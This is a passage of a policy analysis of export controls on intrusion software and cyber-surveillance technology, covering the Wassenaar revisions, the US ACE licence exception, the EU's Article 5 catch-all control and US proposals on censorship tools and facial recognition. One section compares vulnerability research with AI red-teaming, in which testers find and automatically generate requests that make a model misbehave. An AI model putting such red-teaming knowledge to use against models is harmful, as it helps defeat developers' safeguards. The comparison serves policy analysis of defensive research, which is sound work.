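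### The objections of researchers and companies

BIS received almost 300 comments. *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Federal Register notice that introduced the eventual rule, groups the main objections under three headings. Commenters thought the entries captured more than the drafters intended, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research.

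Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, described how the controls would affect his laboratory. His group had studied the security of electricity-grid devices under confidentiality agreements, because the manufacturers would not otherwise provide access. A project under such an agreement loses the fundamental-research exclusion. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so discussing a flaw privately with them could then have become a deemed export. He also pointed to the paid courses that speakers teach at security conferences, usually without publishing the materials.

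BIS had said that it knew of no defensive products that the rule would catch, other than penetration-testing tools. Bratus replied with several examples. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sealed test environments built to communicate with it, and some rescue tools break into ransomware, which criminals use to lock files, to recover the victim's key. The security companies Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition also covered products that protect computers by hooking into the system and modifying its code. Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* warned that the controls could cover automatic software updaters.

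BIS answered that it would not control exploits, anything published, or information on how to find a vulnerability and what causes it. It would control information needed to turn a vulnerability into a reliable tool for defeating protections and extracting data. This distinction is reasonable in principle, since spyware companies sell reliable tools, while researchers mainly want flaws repaired.

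Bratus thought that the line would fail in practice. A competent reader who has a detailed account of what causes an unknown flaw can exploit it, much as someone who understands the quadratic formula can solve quadratic equations. Software makers give priority to flaws that attackers can exploit reliably despite modern protections, so the evidence that persuades a company to fix a flaw is close to the information that BIS wanted to control. BIS could have reduced this problem with clearer guidance, but could not have removed it while the rule classified information by its content alone.

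### Civil-society groups that wanted narrower controls

Not all the critics wanted BIS to abandon the controls. Access, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch, New America's Open Technology Institute and the computer scientist Collin Anderson filed a joint response, *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce...* (2015). They supported licensing for commercial spyware but thought the proposal targeted the wrong things.

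The groups argued that spyware is sold differently from security tools. Companies such as Hacking Team in Italy sold expensive systems to a small number of government customers, promoted them at specialist trade fairs and supported them after the sale. Penetration-testing programs have many private customers and are advertised differently. The groups therefore asked BIS to restore the mass-market exception and broadly permit exports to private users. They wanted the technology control to apply only to government recipients or to military and police uses. Under their proposal, applicants for the remaining licences would submit their marketing material and say which network the product was for.

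The groups wanted stricter rules for government buyers than BIS had proposed. They objected to favourable treatment even for allied governments and asked for a presumption of denial wherever the buyer had a record of abuse. They also wanted BIS to count state-controlled telephone companies as government users, because investigators had found surveillance systems inside such companies' networks. They doubted that BIS should rely on the usual country groups, which the US had not drawn up with human rights in mind. Bahrain, Ethiopia and Morocco were in a relatively trusted group, although all three had been accused of using FinFisher or Hacking Team products against democracy activists.

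In 2014, Bratus and colleagues had suggested a different remedy, replacing the category of intrusion software with "exfiltration software", meaning roughly software that sends out data without the informed permission of the data's creator or the device's user. This describes spying more directly than the official definition. But advertising and web-tracking software also send out data about users, so Bratus and colleagues had to argue separately that the controls would not cover them. Wassenaar's members did not adopt the proposal.

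The joint response accepted that controls would not end the trade, partly because some producers work in countries outside Wassenaar. It still argued that licensing would be useful because governments would learn who was selling what to whom. Governments can get this information without refusing many exports, but the definition has to leave out most of the people with nothing to report.

### Renegotiation and the exemptions of 2017

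The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in response to the comments, and revised its approach after further criticism, including from a committee of the House of Representatives. Part of the problem lay in the Wassenaar text, which other members were also applying, so the department could not have fully solved it by narrowing the US rule, as the civil-society groups had asked. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls at that year's meeting. In December 2016 the US delegation, which now included experts from the security industry, failed to persuade the other members even to narrow the language.

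It succeeded a year later. The December 2017 text made these changes:

- It replaced the control on tools that "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software with one on tools for its "command and control". This made it less likely to catch a test environment for malicious programs.
- It excluded software designed for, and limited to, basic updates and upgrades.
- It exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.

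Vulnerability disclosure here means finding a vulnerability, reporting it to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people responsible for handling it. A further note preserves governments' right to check that exporters use the exemptions honestly.

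The members left the definition of intrusion software unchanged, and Hinck pointed out that security tools with other purposes might still fall under the controls. The exemptions also leave out much research. If two scientists privately exchange an exploitation technique out of general interest, neither is responsible for fixing anything, so the disclosure exemption does not apply. BIS's guidance confirms this, but adds that the work may qualify as fundamental research if the scientists intend to publish it.

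### The US rule of 2021 and its licence exception

BIS published a new rule on 21 October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, give its effective date as 7 March 2022. The rule adopted the 2017 text and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which permits exports of the controlled items to most countries. The main limits are:

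- ACE does not cover the most heavily sanctioned countries.
- It generally does not cover government recipients in countries that raise US security or proliferation concerns. There are narrow allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, for instance for their national incident-response teams.
- In countries of national security concern or under a US arms embargo, such as China, private recipients of intrusion-software items qualify only if they are US subsidiaries, banks, insurers or civilian medical institutions, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Deemed exports escape this limit.
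- It never applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without the permission of its owner, operator or administrator.

The last condition does the most to separate spyware from security testing, because a company that hires a penetration tester has agreed to the attack and the target of police spyware has not. A US spyware company would therefore need a licence even to supply a friendly government, which is close to what the civil-society groups had wanted. The condition also does not depend on whether a program is technically offensive or defensive.

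Exporters relying on ACE must still check carefully who receives what. They can send private notes on a flaw to a government agency that will repair it, because the 2017 exemption removes such notes from the entry regardless of the recipient. They may need a licence to send the same agency a tool for generating exploits. In another of BIS's examples, an American trains the security staff of a corporate partner in a country of concern. ACE covers the training, but if local officials attend and may receive controlled material, the trainer needs a licence.

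BIS expected the rule to have minimal impact because of its limited scope. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) considered the ACE licence exception too dependent on the facts of each case to be useful for more than a narrow subset of transactions. These assessments measured different things, since few exports may lead to a licence application, but many exporters still have to work out whether they need to apply. Independent researchers seldom have a lawyer to help them do this.

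The stated purpose of the controls had also become less clear, because human rights featured more in their origins and publicity than in their legal form. According to Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), the Commerce Department wanted to ensure that US companies were "not fueling authoritarian practices". But the rule controls the items for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The 2015 proposal had included human rights in a dedicated review policy for these items, based on regional stability, but the 2021 rule did not use regional stability as a ground for control.

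### Effects on the spyware trade and on research

The best-known evidence about the trade comes from documents leaked from Hacking Team in July 2015, which showed customers in Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and other countries. The EU had added intrusion software to its control list only that year, so most of these sales came too early to show whether the control worked. The leak also exposed flaws that Hacking Team had been exploiting, which led software makers to repair them. Adobe, for example, issued emergency updates.

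Licensing gave European authorities new leverage over the two companies that campaigners named most often. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, so the company needed individual permission for sales outside the EU. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. By then the group had collapsed. These cases show that the controls could cause trouble for individual exporters, but not that fewer governments obtained spyware, because a customer who loses one supplier can look for another. Hinck wrote in early 2018 that revelations about European sales to Middle Eastern governments were continuing.

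There are far more predictions than measurements of how the controls affect research. *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* records that many commenters expected the 2015 proposal to chill "white hat" research, which is intended to improve security. Bratus, who knew his field well, was also predicting the effects of a rule that never took effect. BIS was likewise making a forecast when it said the 2021 rule would have minimal impact.

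At least one loss is on record. In 2015, under the 2013 text, HP's Zero Day Initiative, which buys exploits and passes them to software makers for repair, cancelled its hacking contest in Japan, blaming the difficulty of getting licences quickly enough in Wassenaar countries. Because the contest was defensive work, the fear of a chilling effect had some basis, but one cancellation cannot show how widespread the effect was. A better test would compare the flaws that European and American researchers reported across borders between 2015 and 2017, when the EU controlled intrusion software without the later exemptions and the US did not yet apply the control.

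### The controls in 2026 and the parallel with AI red-teaming

The US controls have been stable since 2022. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022) settled the terms of the licence exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) in May of that year. Soliman and colleagues report that BIS also added a matching restriction to the licence exception for encryption products. This matters because many penetration-testing tools contain encryption and fall under the encryption entries instead. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* shows the exception still in force in August 2026 with its May 2022 wording. The EU has since added a separate catch-all control for cyber-surveillance items.

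AI red-teaming is structured like vulnerability research. A tester who finds a request that makes a model misbehave reports it to the developer, who can retrain the model or add a filter. The request corresponds to the exploit, and the tester's explanation of why it works corresponds to the private notes in the researcher's email. Some testers also build systems that produce such requests automatically, similar to programs that generate exploits. Until the developer responds, anyone with this material can use it against the model. Bratus's objection also applies, since a tester who understands why a model fails can usually make it fail again. A rule that classified red-teaming results by their content would have difficulty controlling offensive knowledge without also restricting defensive knowledge.

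Wassenaar's members dealt with this by asking who receives the information and for what purpose. The first question can be harder to answer for AI because it may be unclear who is "responsible" for repairing a weakness. A software company can usually repair its own product, but one weakness may affect AI models from many developers, and nobody can recall model weights that users have already downloaded.

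The 2017 exemption rests on the assumption that repairing a flaw is good for the people who use the system, which is usually true of a phone or a power grid. But if the system is a filter that a government uses to block political speech, the flaw is what lets people get around it, and reporting the flaw helps the censor. Anyone who models a licence exception for AI safety work on ACE would therefore have to consider what the repaired system is for.

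## The EU's 2021 rules on exports of cyber-surveillance technology

The EU copies the Wassenaar lists into Annex I of its export law, and exporters need a licence for anything in that annex. In 2021 it added a catch-all control for surveillance tools outside the annex, which applies when a buyer may use them for repression. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024) compares the EU and US systems. At the time, the United States had no catch-all control based on human rights, and Britain had not adopted the EU's version.

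### What the Parliament, the member states and industry wanted

The EU first responded to the Arab Spring with sanctions. In December 2011 it restricted exports to Syria of equipment for monitoring the internet and telephone networks, and it later did the same for Iran and Venezuela. These sanctions each covered one country, but the European Parliament wanted a general rule. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), the Parliament's foreign affairs committee asked in 2012 for closer monitoring of exports for mass surveillance. It asked for the same for products that block websites and filter search results, but the eventual law dealt only with surveillance.

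The European Commission published its proposal in September 2016. It wanted a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance technology that buyers might use to violate human rights, and an "autonomous list" of items that the EU would control without waiting for Wassenaar. The list began with monitoring centres and data-retention systems, which Germany had controlled on its own since 2015. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, gives the fullest account of the negotiations.

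The Parliament supported most of the proposal, but wanted the catch-all control to cover any violation of human rights, not only serious ones. It also proposed excluding some security research. Several member states opposed the autonomous list because they thought such controls should be agreed multilaterally, and opponents warned that European companies would lose business to foreign competitors. The Council, which represents national governments, removed cyber-surveillance from the binding articles and mentioned it only in an introductory recital. Industry groups also objected to the catch-all control because they considered it too vague and doubted that companies could assess human rights risks as part of everyday exporting.

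In 2019 the Dutch news outlet De Correspondent reported that two Dutch companies were selling facial recognition technology to China's Ministry of Public Security, and that the technology could also recognise emotions and ethnicity. In 2020 Amnesty International reported more sales by companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands.

In November 2020 the negotiators dropped the autonomous list but kept the catch-all control, which became Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821. The Commission's definition had centred on "covert intrusion", or hacking, and included tools that damage a system. The final text refers instead to "covert surveillance", which can include software that identifies people without hacking, but not tools that only damage systems or jam communications. The law took effect in September 2021. When it was adopted, Human Rights Watch's *EU Robustly Carry Out New Surveillance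 Tech Rules* (2021) described the improvements as "so fragile" that everything would depend on how rigorously governments applied them.

### How Article 5 works

A company in France wants to sell software to a foreign interior ministry. The software searches stored video for a particular face. It is not listed in Annex I, so the company needs a licence only if Article 5 applies.

The software must first be a cyber-surveillance item, which the European Union (2021) defines as a dual-use item "specially designed" for watching people covertly through information and telecommunication systems. The item may monitor or analyse the data in those systems, or extract or collect it.

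The control then depends on what the ministry will do with the software. Article 5 covers use in connection with internal repression, serious violations of human rights, or serious violations of international humanitarian law, which protects people in armed conflict. It does not define these harms, but the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) use a definition of internal repression from the EU's 2008 rules on arms exports, which includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. A human rights violation can be serious because it is widespread or systematic, or because it severely affects the victims. Findings by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe are significant evidence, but an authority can act without them.

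A licence requirement can arise in three ways:

- **Notice from the authority.** The French authority informs the company that the ministry intends, or may intend, a prohibited use. The company then needs a licence, much as a US company does after receiving an "is informed" letter.
- **The exporter's awareness.** The company learns from its own checks that the ministry intends a prohibited use. It must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
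- **The exporter's suspicion.** A member state may pass a law that requires a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspecting a prohibited use.

The French authority can therefore act on a possibility, while a company has to report only what it knows. France has not adopted the stricter rule, which also covers what a company suspects. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists nine states that have, including Denmark, Italy and Sweden, and Belgium has done so in part. Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Greece have not. Fifteen states apply the equivalent rule to unlisted items for weapons programmes and certain military uses, so some governments apply a suspicion rule to those items but not to surveillance technology.

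If France requires a licence, the ministry could try a supplier in another member state. To limit this, France must tell the other states and the Commission about the requirement, unless it considers the information too sensitive. The other states have 30 working days to review it, and can ask for up to 30 more in exceptional cases. If all 27 agree that essentially identical transactions should need a licence, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations in the EU's Official Journal. "Essentially identical" means that the items have nearly the same technical characteristics and go to the same end user or recipient.

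A single state can block publication, just as one member can block a change to the Wassenaar lists. States must review published entries at least once a year and consider supporting their addition to international control lists. They also share information about refusals, so an authority can consult the state that refused an essentially identical sale.

### Technical assistance and research

The regulation has a separate article on technical assistance, which includes repairs, training, advice and sharing working knowledge or skills. It covers help given from the EU, help that EU residents and businesses give while abroad, and help given to residents of non-EU countries who are visiting the EU. The last of these resembles a US deemed export, but depends on where the visitor lives rather than on citizenship.

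Under this article, a provider needs a licence when the authority gives notice that assistance with an Annex I item may serve a weapons programme, a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or illegally exported military equipment. A provider who is aware of such a use must notify the authority. Member states may extend the control to unlisted items, but only for the same uses. The article does not include the human rights test in Article 5, so a European engineer who teaches a police force to operate an interception system would not need a licence under it merely because the police will use the system against dissidents.

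How the rules classify help can depend on the form it takes. The European Union counts emailing software or technology abroad, making it available online, or describing the technology over the telephone as an export. If the engineer emailed a manual that met the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, it could come under Article 5, while a lesson in the police station would be technical assistance.

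The article on technical assistance exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research, as defined in the technology notes to Annex I. It also exempts the minimum help needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that already has an export licence. Article 5 contains no research exemption. This probably matters little for published papers, since few would be "specially designed" for covert surveillance, but researchers have to rely on the definition of cyber-surveillance items for protection.

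### The 2024 guidelines

Article 5 calls for guidelines to help exporters, but these appeared only in October 2024, three years after the law took effect. They are not binding.

An item is "specially designed" for covert surveillance if that was the main purpose of its development and design, even if it has other uses. A 2023 draft included anything "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complained in its *Recommendations in Response to EU Commission's Public Consultation Guidelines* (2023) that this lowered the threshold and departed from established practice in some member states. The final version is closer to what the association wanted and narrower than the reading of van Daalen and colleagues, who would have included any technology with particular design features for covert surveillance.

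Surveillance is "covert" when people cannot objectively expect it, and so have no chance to avoid it or change their behaviour. Surveillance with a visible camera can still be covert if the operator uses the footage for purposes that people do not know about.

The guidelines apply these tests to several products that use AI or supply data to it:

| Product | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
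| Cameras that film a public place | Outside the definition, because they do not take data from information or telecommunication systems |
| Cameras combined with AI or big-data analysis | The whole system could be a cyber-surveillance item |
| Facial or emotion recognition for identification or authentication | Not automatically covered |
| Facial or emotion recognition that can analyse stored video | Could be covered, if its developers specially designed it for covert surveillance |
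| Purely commercial software for billing, marketing or network security | Generally outside the control |

These examples do not settle whether a language model's content filter would meet the definition. The French company's software could plausibly meet it because it searches stored video, but only if it was designed mainly for covert surveillance. A company that developed the same software to help shops find lost children could reasonably conclude that its product does not meet the definition.

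An exporter is "aware" of a prohibited use only if it has positive knowledge of it, and a theoretical risk is not enough. But Germany's export authority warns that deliberately ignoring an obvious sign of such use may amount to awareness.

The guidelines set out four steps for checking a transaction:

1. **Classify the item.** The exporter compares its technical features with the definition and with the surveillance tools in Annex I.
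2. **Consider how someone could misuse it,** including as a component of a larger system. Warning signs include marketing that refers to covert surveillance, past misuse of a similar product, and an entry for such a product in the Official Journal.
3. **Examine the buyer and any intermediaries.** The exporter reviews the stated use, the human rights situation in the destination and the risk of diversion. Warning signs include an obvious relationship between the end user and a government with a record of repression, or earlier exports by the end user to countries that misused such tools.
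4. **Act on the findings.** The exporter stops activities that contribute to abuse, plans how to prevent it and notifies the authority.

Commentators disagree about whether the regulation requires companies to carry out due diligence. Van Daalen and colleagues read it as requiring a human rights impact assessment, and the guidelines also describe due diligence as a requirement. But Human Rights Watch concludes that the law does not compel exporters to look for risks. Article 5 refers to an exporter's "due diligence findings" but does not separately require the exporter to produce any, so a company that checked very little might have a defence.

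### Licences and refusals

The European Commission has published figures for cyber-surveillance exports in its annual reports. *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) gives the figures for 2021 and 2022, and *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives those for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Licences granted | Refusals | Refusals as a share of decisions |
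|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The Commission changed its method for the 2022 data, so the comparison with 2021 is uncertain. The fall since then could mean that authorities have become more willing to approve sales, or that companies no longer apply when they expect a refusal. The published totals do not show which sales the authorities refused, so readers cannot use them to distinguish between these explanations.

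Most applications are for tools that were already in Annex I. Member states received 320 applications in 2024, covering 71 destinations. Telecommunications interception systems accounted for 233 applications, communication monitoring software for 46 and intrusion software for 18. About 23 were for everything else, including any unlisted items. In October 2024 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that authorities and exporters had made only limited use of the catch-all control, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it.

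Reported infringements of the dual-use rules rose from 110 in 2022 to 270 in 2024, and penalties rose from 30 to 144. But these totals cover all dual-use goods, from machine tools to nuclear equipment, and do not show how many cases involved surveillance technology.

Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 member states to find out where the technology was going. Seven supplied their data, and several others said they had reported no such exports. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or did not reply. The responses showed that Bulgaria had exported intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, and that Poland had licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Both destinations have well-documented records of spying on journalists and critics. The Star's *Europe exports spyware to human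 rights abusers, watchdog says* (2026) reported that the findings involved at least six member states.

These records show that governments approved sales to states with a history of abuse, but they do not identify the products or connect them to particular victims. Poland's government replied that several agencies had assessed the sale and found no risk to human rights. Bulgaria's government said it does not allow exports that conflict with its human rights commitments, and declined to discuss details. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) covers licences from 2018 to 2023, so Bulgaria approved such exports before and after the new law.

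Outsiders cannot easily check these decisions, because the Commission reports items and destinations separately. It told Human Rights Watch that combining the data could reveal exporters' identities or commercial secrets, because so few companies export these tools. Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation calls for the combined information, and that the records it obtained contained no company names. The Commission's concern is plausible for a country with one known exporter, but it is a weak reason to withhold the combined data for every country.

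### Whether the definition is too narrow or too vague

Critics who find the definition too narrow can point to MSAB, a Swedish company whose tools bypass a phone's passcode and extract messages, photographs and location records. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the controls because the guidelines exclude forensic tools not specially designed for covert surveillance. According to trade data, MSAB has exported to India every year since 2023. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence of misuse there, but Indian authorities have faced accusations of hacking activists and journalists since at least 2019.

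Facial recognition presents a similar problem. SIPRI points out that many of the most worrying uses rely on visible cameras, so the surveillance is hard to describe as covert. The guidelines partly address this by including undisclosed uses of footage, but the software might still fall outside the definition if a government openly announced that it was using facial recognition. The Dutch sales to China that influenced the negotiations involved this technology, so the law may not cover one of the cases its supporters had in mind.

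Defenders of a narrow definition can argue that a wider one could disrupt trade in legitimate cybersecurity tools. According to SIPRI, states have avoided listing technology with ordinary civilian uses because they fear this disruption, and the reaction to the 2015 US proposal on intrusion software suggests that the fear is reasonable. A wider definition would also not have stopped the Bulgarian and Polish exports, because they involved types of technology that already needed licences and the authorities chose not to refuse the licences.

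Companies complain that the same definition is too vague. DIGITALEUROPE argued that exporters cannot be expected to follow guidance on repression that the EU wrote for government licensing officers, and that a component maker cannot predict what its customers' customers will build. It asked for a decision tree, examples of products and buyers, and an EU-wide list of excluded parties or countries. SIPRI agreed that the final guidelines lacked examples and suggested that officials and campaigners develop case studies together.

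The case for an open definition is that control lists take years to change, while companies can sell a new surveillance tool immediately. A company that is unsure can also ask its authority, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the answer, and a buyer may not wait. A list of excluded buyers would be easier to apply, but it would have the same gaps as the US Entity List, including unlisted subsidiaries and intermediaries. It would therefore work better alongside the catch-all control than as a replacement.

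### The evaluation that began in 2026

The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the regulation in June 2026. The evaluation will examine whether the law has helped protect fundamental rights, avoided unnecessary burdens on trade and promoted international research collaboration, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The targeted consultation closed on 11 September.

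Human Rights Watch wants the EU to publish the exporter, end user, destination, value and outcome of each licence application. It also wants companies to carry out and publish proper risk assessments, including for listed items, and wants authorities to withhold licences when those assessments reveal a danger.

In a January 2024 policy paper, the Commission revived the autonomous list in another form, proposing EU-wide controls on items that international groups had failed to list because of blockages or delays. The stated aim was to protect international and European security, not human rights, but efforts to list surveillance tools can face the same blockages and delays. SIPRI considered it unlikely that Wassenaar's members would soon list services that exploit phone networks to find a user's location, because the group is politically divided. Until the EU lists such services itself, it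 can control them mainly through Article 5.

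## US proposals to control censorship tools and facial recognition

The EU's 2021 law covers surveillance but not products that block websites or filter search results. From 2006 to 2013, some members of the US Congress tried to restrict sales of censorship tools, but Congress never passed the restrictions. In 2024, BIS proposed controls on facial recognition and on exports to foreign security services, but it does not appear to have adopted them. It had made a smaller change in 2020, when it began to consider human rights in reviewing almost all licence applications.

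### The Global Online Freedom Act

Christopher Smith, a Republican congressman from New Jersey, introduced the first Global Online Freedom Act in February 2006, after critics accused American internet companies of helping China censor the web and pursue dissidents. *The Internet, Human Rights, and U.S. Foreign Policy* (Fidler 2012) traces four further versions up to December 2011, two of them prompted partly by the Arab Spring.

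Early versions of the Global Online Freedom Act would mainly have regulated how companies behaved in repressive countries. According to *House panel OKs global rules for U.S. Net firms*, a news report reposted on the Infowarrior mailing list, the 2006 bill named China and eight other countries, including Iran, Tunisia and Vietnam. Search engines would have had to tell the State Department how their results were censored there. Internet providers that blocked US government sites, such as Voice of America, would have risked fines of up to $2 million per offence. The 2007 version, as described in a House of Representatives committee report, and the *Global Online Freedom Act of 2009* provided only for a feasibility study on export controls.

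The *Global Online Freedom Act of 2012*, an amended text that a House subcommittee approved that March, contained an actual export control. It would have worked in three steps:

1. Each year the Secretary of State would designate as "internet-restricting" any country whose government was responsible for a systematic pattern of substantial restrictions on internet freedom.
2. The Secretary of Commerce would keep a list of goods and technology that help foreign governments to carry out censorship or surveillance through telecommunications.
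3. Exports of listed items to government users in the designated countries would be illegal, unless the President certified to Congress that a particular sale was in the national interest.

Government users included any telecommunications company or internet provider that the state owned, even in part. A fully private provider could still have bought the same equipment, even if local law required it to censor its customers.

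### Separating censorship from ordinary filtering

Ordinary networks also filter traffic, so the drafters needed a way to exclude routine filtering from the controls. The 2009 bill had defined "Internet jamming" as censoring, blocking, monitoring or restricting access to the internet or its content with technologies such as firewalls and filters. That definition covers a school's web filter as well as a national censorship system.

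The 2012 text instead based the list on purpose. An item belonged on it if its "primary purpose" was to help a foreign government gain the ability to censor or spy, or if it was "specifically configured" to do so. Controlling the item also had to be effective in keeping that ability from the government. Read strictly, this condition would have excluded equipment that the government could easily buy elsewhere.

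The bill defined more carefully which countries would be designated. Restrictions did not count against a country if they served a legitimate law enforcement purpose, meaning they enforced a published and reasonably specific law protecting health, safety or morals. Suppressing peaceful political, religious or ideological expression could never qualify. A country could therefore block incitement to violence without being designated, but not the website of a peaceful opposition party.

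None of this applied directly to the list of products. The export provisions did not define "censorship", so officials would have had to decide whether, for example, a system for blocking child abuse images gave a government the ability to censor.

Figliola (2012), in *Promoting Global Internet Freedom*, a Congressional Research Service paper, sets out the argument that such technology is neutral and only its use is repressive. Internet providers need programs that catch spam and viruses, and repressive governments use the same programs to censor and monitor traffic. Citing a Cisco executive's 2008 Senate testimony, Figliola adds that companies could not completely remove these features without risking significant network disruption.

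The argument is a good objection to the 2009 definition but a weaker one to the 2012 definition, because a router with a virus filter is neither made mainly for censorship nor specially configured for it. However, a government could buy the ordinary router and configure it to censor.

### Why the Act never passed

The 2007 version went furthest, with approval from three committees. By May 2012 the full House had not voted on any version, and nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Smith tried again with the *Global Online Freedom Act of 2013*, which kept the same export test. The House referred it to three committees, and it never became law.

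Fidler attributes the bill's lack of progress to too little political support. Technology companies opposed the criminal penalties in the early versions, and a Microsoft executive called the 2006 bill's approach "unproductive". A commentator quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argued that the bill would handicap American firms against Chinese rivals, which did not have to follow such rules. CNET News published a warning that people might have less freedom online if American companies left.

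The 2012 version dropped the criminal penalties and required internet companies to disclose their human rights policies to investors. Access, a digital rights group, feared that the government would designate its adversaries as internet-restricting countries but not its allies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called the bill an important step forward but noted concerns that export controls could keep useful technology from activists. Limiting the ban to government users reduced that risk but did not remove it, because in some countries most people, including dissidents, get internet access through a state-owned provider.

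### Crime-control rules and the 2020 change

BIS already had a set of human-rights-based controls, which it calls crime controls, on police equipment such as polygraphs, fingerprint analysers and electronic tags for prisoners. Exporters need a licence to send these items to most countries other than NATO members and certain other military allies.

Until 6 October 2020, BIS generally approved license applications for crime control items unless there was civil disorder in the destination or evidence that its government may have violated human rights. *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (BIS, 2020) replaced the second condition with a risk that someone will use the items to violate or abuse human rights. Officials no longer had to rely on the government's past record and could consider what a private buyer might do.

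The amendment also extended this policy to items that need a licence for any other reason except protecting scarce domestic supplies, if the recipient could use them "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". BIS named censorship, surveillance, detention and excessive force among these abuses, and singled out telecommunications, information security and sensor items.

ArentFox Schiff's *Human Rights Now Part of US Export Licensing Review* highlighted how many applications this affected. But lawyers writing on LexBlog pointed out that the amendment imposed no new licence requirements, and thought officials had often considered human rights before, though less formally. For example, companies that could export web-filtering software without a licence before October 2020 could still do so afterwards.

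On the same day, BIS added water cannon for riot control to the crime-control list. Congress had banned licences for sales of crowd-control equipment to the Hong Kong police, and water cannon were the only items in the ban that BIS did not already control for Hong Kong. BIS could describe water cannon more simply than censorship software, because a water cannon built for riots has few other uses.

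The 2020 policy seems to have survived later changes to the crime-control rules. BIS gave firearms a separate review policy in April 2024 but largely reversed it in September 2025. Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule and Revises ECCNs for Firearms* (2025) describes this as essentially a return to the position at the end of Donald Trump's first term, when the 2020 policy was already in force.

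Other governments have accepted a similar principle. In March 2023 the United States and more than twenty other countries endorsed a code of conduct under the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which the US had launched with Australia, Denmark and Norway in 2021. They agreed to consider human rights when licensing exports of dual-use items that buyers could misuse for serious abuses. The code is voluntary and has no common list of products, so each government decides what to control.

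### The facial-recognition proposal of July 2024

In July 2020 BIS asked for comments on possible controls on facial recognition and other surveillance technology. Half of the 22 responses favoured controls based on end uses and end users over controls on listed items. Exporters argued that the items are widely available and have many uses, so a list would be too broad and soon out of date. They mentioned cars that recognise their owners and airports that use facial recognition for safety. Other commenters described governments that use facial recognition to track people and link their movements to blood types, fingerprints and DNA.

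BIS responded on 29 July 2024 by proposing both kinds of control. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) would add facial recognition systems and related software and technology to the crime-control list. The software entry covered programs specially designed to analyse and match facial features for facial recognition. It excluded software that only detects a person or object, or only checks whether someone may unlock a device or enter a building.

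In its explanation, BIS described a narrower category of systems, those "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning". These words did not appear in the proposed entries, which exporters would have used to classify their products. A program that sorts family photographs by recognising the people in them might have needed a licence, because it matches facial features to identify people.

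Some airports have screens that scan a traveller's face and display the right flight and gate. If the system keeps the images in a database that the police can search, it may assist surveillance as well as help passengers. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review could not tell whether BIS would control such a system.

BIS also considered whether the people being scanned had consented, but it no longer saw a practical difference between systems that need their permission and systems that operators can use secretly. Cameras are now small enough to hide, and the matching software works the same way in either case. This is a reason to doubt the EU's approach, which depends on whether a product's developers designed it for covert surveillance.

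### The proposed restrictions on foreign security services

The second part of the proposal concerned buyers, and defined a "foreign-security end user" as any governmental or other entity with the authority to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force in its official duties. The definition covered bodies from national ministries to town police forces. It also covered others who perform such functions, and could include prisons, forensic laboratories, labour camps and genetic data centres. It excluded civilian ambulance, fire and rescue services.

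Exporters would have needed a licence for any item on the Commerce Control List if they knew it was meant for such a body in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or in a state sponsor of terrorism. BIS would have reviewed each application individually, with a presumption of denial where the risk of human rights abuse was unacceptable. It planned to make allowances for items needed for public health or safety, such as protecting lives at railway stations. Items not on any control list would have been exempt from this requirement unless BIS gave notice that a particular sale or buyer needed a licence.

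The proposal would also have restricted help from US persons, using a power over support for foreign security services that Congress granted in December 2022. This restriction would have covered only help to bodies that BIS had marked with a special footnote on the Entity List. An American engineer could therefore have needed a licence to assist a marked police bureau even if no US product was involved. Current rules do not require a licence for such help in cases of domestic repression.

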